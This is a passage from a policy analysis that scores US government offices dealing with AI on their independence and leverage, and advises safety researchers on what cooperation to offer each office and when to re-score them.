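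An office that is mixed on all four tests scores 4 out of 8, so the pass mark becomes 5. All of these scores except the Force's are again based on January documents.

| Office | Fourth question | Reason | New total | Total rule | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI office | 0 | Its head reports to the officials who want speed | 0 | Fail | Fail |
| Operational test office | 2 | The law has it report to Congress, and a major weapon normally has to wait for its report | 8 | Pass | Pass |
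| DARPA's assurance programmes | 1? | Little public evidence about unwelcome results | 6 | Pass | Pass |
| NSA's AI Security Center | 0 | A government board decides whether to disclose an unknown flaw | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| NSA's signals-intelligence side | 0 | The same board decides, and most of the work is secret | 2 to 3 | Fail | Fail |
| IARPA's programmes | 1? | Little public evidence about unwelcome results | 6 | Pass | Pass |
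| Genesis leadership | 0 | Its annual report goes to the president | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| NNSA | 0 | It can't hold back a model, and Anthropic published the best-known results | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| Commerce's testing centre | 0 | No statute protects its task or its reports | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| BIS | 1 | It can refuse a licence, but the president can change the policy | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| American AI Exports Program | 0 | It promotes sales and can't block them | 1 | Fail | Fail |
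| Super Intelligence Force | 0 | It advises the president and can't order a company to do anything | 4 | Fail | Fail |

The new question gives the Commerce centre a 0, but the centre still passes the total rule with exactly 5 points. Only the veto excludes it. The veto then also excludes the NSA's centre, which was a hit, so the number of hits stays at five. (Nobody has really tested the NSA centre's independence, because a warning that Chinese companies copy American models was hardly unwelcome in Washington.)

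The question also fails for the operational test office, which gets a 2 because a statute requires it to report. Officials can ignore a statute until a court or Congress makes them comply. By August the office wasn't fully meeting the requirement, although Congress still received its reports, so it would score a 1 today.

Worse, the question was based on these cases. It exists because the Commerce centre lost its voice, so flagging the centre is not evidence that the question works. Testing it would require offices whose conduct isn't yet known.

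The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its job is to coordinate the department's AI cases, prevent misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It would score 1 for mission and 2 for compute. It would also score 1 for China, because its founding memo ties the work to American leadership. It would score 0 on the fourth question, since the attorney general or people he picks run it, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges.

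That score of 0 predicts that in 2027 the task force will support cases against thieves and fraudsters but won't take on a large American developer against the White House's wishes. If it does, the score was wrong. A year without such a case would be much weaker evidence that the score was right, because there may be no case to bring.

For now, the fourth question is better used to decide the terms of a partnership than counted in the total. A score of 0 on it is a reason not to let the office be the only holder of a finding.

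### What kind of cooperation each score supports

| January result | What to offer | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| High: passes both rules | Joint testing, loaned staff, support for its budget in Congress | Exclusive control of the results |
| Mixed: passes only one rule | Information about a particular threat, on narrow written terms | General advice that would also help deliver or sell AI faster |
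| Low: fails both rules | Public criticism, evidence to Congress, urgent warnings about a danger to people | Staff, tools and endorsements |

Joint testing suits the Commerce centre, but the centre scored 0 on the fourth question, so a laboratory or university should get written permission to publish its own methods and results before the work starts. It should also send findings to the office and the developer at the same time, so that a later order to stop publishing can't keep the developer from learning about a flaw. This doesn't work for classified findings, and a researcher who takes a security clearance has to accept that the government may decide what they can say about the work.

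BIS and the NNSA are mixed cases, so narrower help suits them. A researcher could tell BIS how smugglers disguise chip shipments without advising it on how to keep China as far behind as possible. Helping the NNSA recognise weapons questions in chatbot conversations is also suitable, because both sides can write down in advance what the work covers.

The terms of an agreement matter more when leverage is high, so a mistake in advice to BIS could do much more damage than a mistake in advice to the NSA's centre. The exports programme had so little leverage in January that criticising it was probably not worth the time. The Pentagon's AI office, however, is worth criticising in detail.

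### Is it worth joining a low-scoring office to improve it?

The best case for joining the Pentagon's AI office is that its decisions will affect millions of users whether or not safety researchers take part. Someone will write the testing standards that Congress ordered, and if no specialist in dangerous model behaviour applies, they may cover only whether a tool works for its users. A person who writes the first draft will have far more effect than an outsider who criticises the finished document.

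But a specialist can't change what the office's superiors count, and the standards team's leader still reports monthly on speed. Having a respected researcher on staff also helps the office answer its critics, even if nobody takes the researcher's advice. Even a senior job doesn't guarantee influence. Collin Burns lasted only days as head of the Commerce centre, an office with a far better score.

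Outsiders may also struggle to find out who is responsible for what. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the Pentagon's AI office changed its name in November, its website listed only two officials, and spokespeople wouldn't confirm who ran Maven, its main battlefield AI system. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told her that being open about leadership during a transition "builds trust". Someone offered a job there should at least know who can overrule them.

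On balance, joining makes sense only for a specific task with a deadline, under a named official who can act on the advice. The testing standards could qualify. A general post "improving safety" wouldn't, because the researcher could never tell that it had failed. It also helps to decide beforehand on reasons to leave, such as an order to drop tests for harm to outsiders.

A researcher could also work on the same problem from a federally funded research centre, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using these centres as third-party assessors under the June order, because the NSA's director currently both sets the threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so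 they don't depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the Pentagon, though, and officials would still make the final decision, so an assessor who caught a mistake couldn't stop a release.

### When to score an office again

A scorer should start again when an office gets a new statute, budget, metric, head or reporting line. A new name alone isn't enough.

The Pentagon's AI office shows why. According to ExecutiveGov, its programmes continued under the new name, and it had reported to Emil Michael since August 2025. Cameron Stanley's arrival as its head in January was a better reason to review its scores than the name change. Even that may not change a score, since the memo that set the office's metrics applied to whoever ran it. But a scorer who finds that an office deleted its organisation chart when it changed its name should add a question mark to any score that relied on the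 chart.

According to Arnold & Porter, the renaming order could still matter if Congress adopts a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence", because a wider or narrower definition could change which systems existing laws cover.

Budgets can change an office's size without changing its task. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* reports that CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps protect civilian networks, had 2,389 employees in December 2025, down from about 3,300 in January 2025. Its mission score would have been the same in both months. The administration later planned to hire hundreds of people but had also proposed cutting nearly 900 more posts, so the agency's leverage score could rise or fall in 2027.

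Some of the next triggers already have dates:

| Date | Event | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Stopgap funding expires | Budgets for Genesis and other offices that depend on annual funding |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress takes office | New statutes, and whether offices answer questions |
| Mid-January | The NSA expects its reorganisation to be complete | Who the AI Security Center reports to |
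| 12 February | The Super Intelligence Force's report is due | Who receives incident reports and who can publish them |
| June | The Pentagon's AI testing standards are due | Whether a bad result can stop a purchase |

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Until then, they are mostly limited to requesting information. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren was still demanding that the commerce and energy secretaries answer earlier oversight requests, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). A majority can call hearings, issue subpoenas and write the first draft of spending bills. Some members are preparing to use these powers. In November, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats asked AmeriCorps, a volunteering agency that does not work on AI, to promise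 in writing to preserve its records.

A committee that can compel testimony gives a silenced office another way to be heard, and could get the Pentagon's test reports back online. But a subpoena can lead to months in court, and Trump can veto a bill to protect the testers. Investigations could also lead officials to put less in writing. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will look into what the AI companies did over the past two years, which may leave less time to establish the Commerce centre in law.

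The Force's report won't by itself justify new scores, because a recommendation counts for only a little more than a speech. New scores would depend on whether the president turns it into orders, budgets or reporting duties. The Force's leaders have suggested different approaches. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Scott Kupor has suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to check the auditors' work and enforce the law, MeriTalk reports. If the government adopts Kupor's version, it will need staff who can check auditors' claims about frontier models, and the Commerce centre is the obvious candidate to provide them. That role would give the centre much more leverage, so its 0 on the fourth question would matter more.
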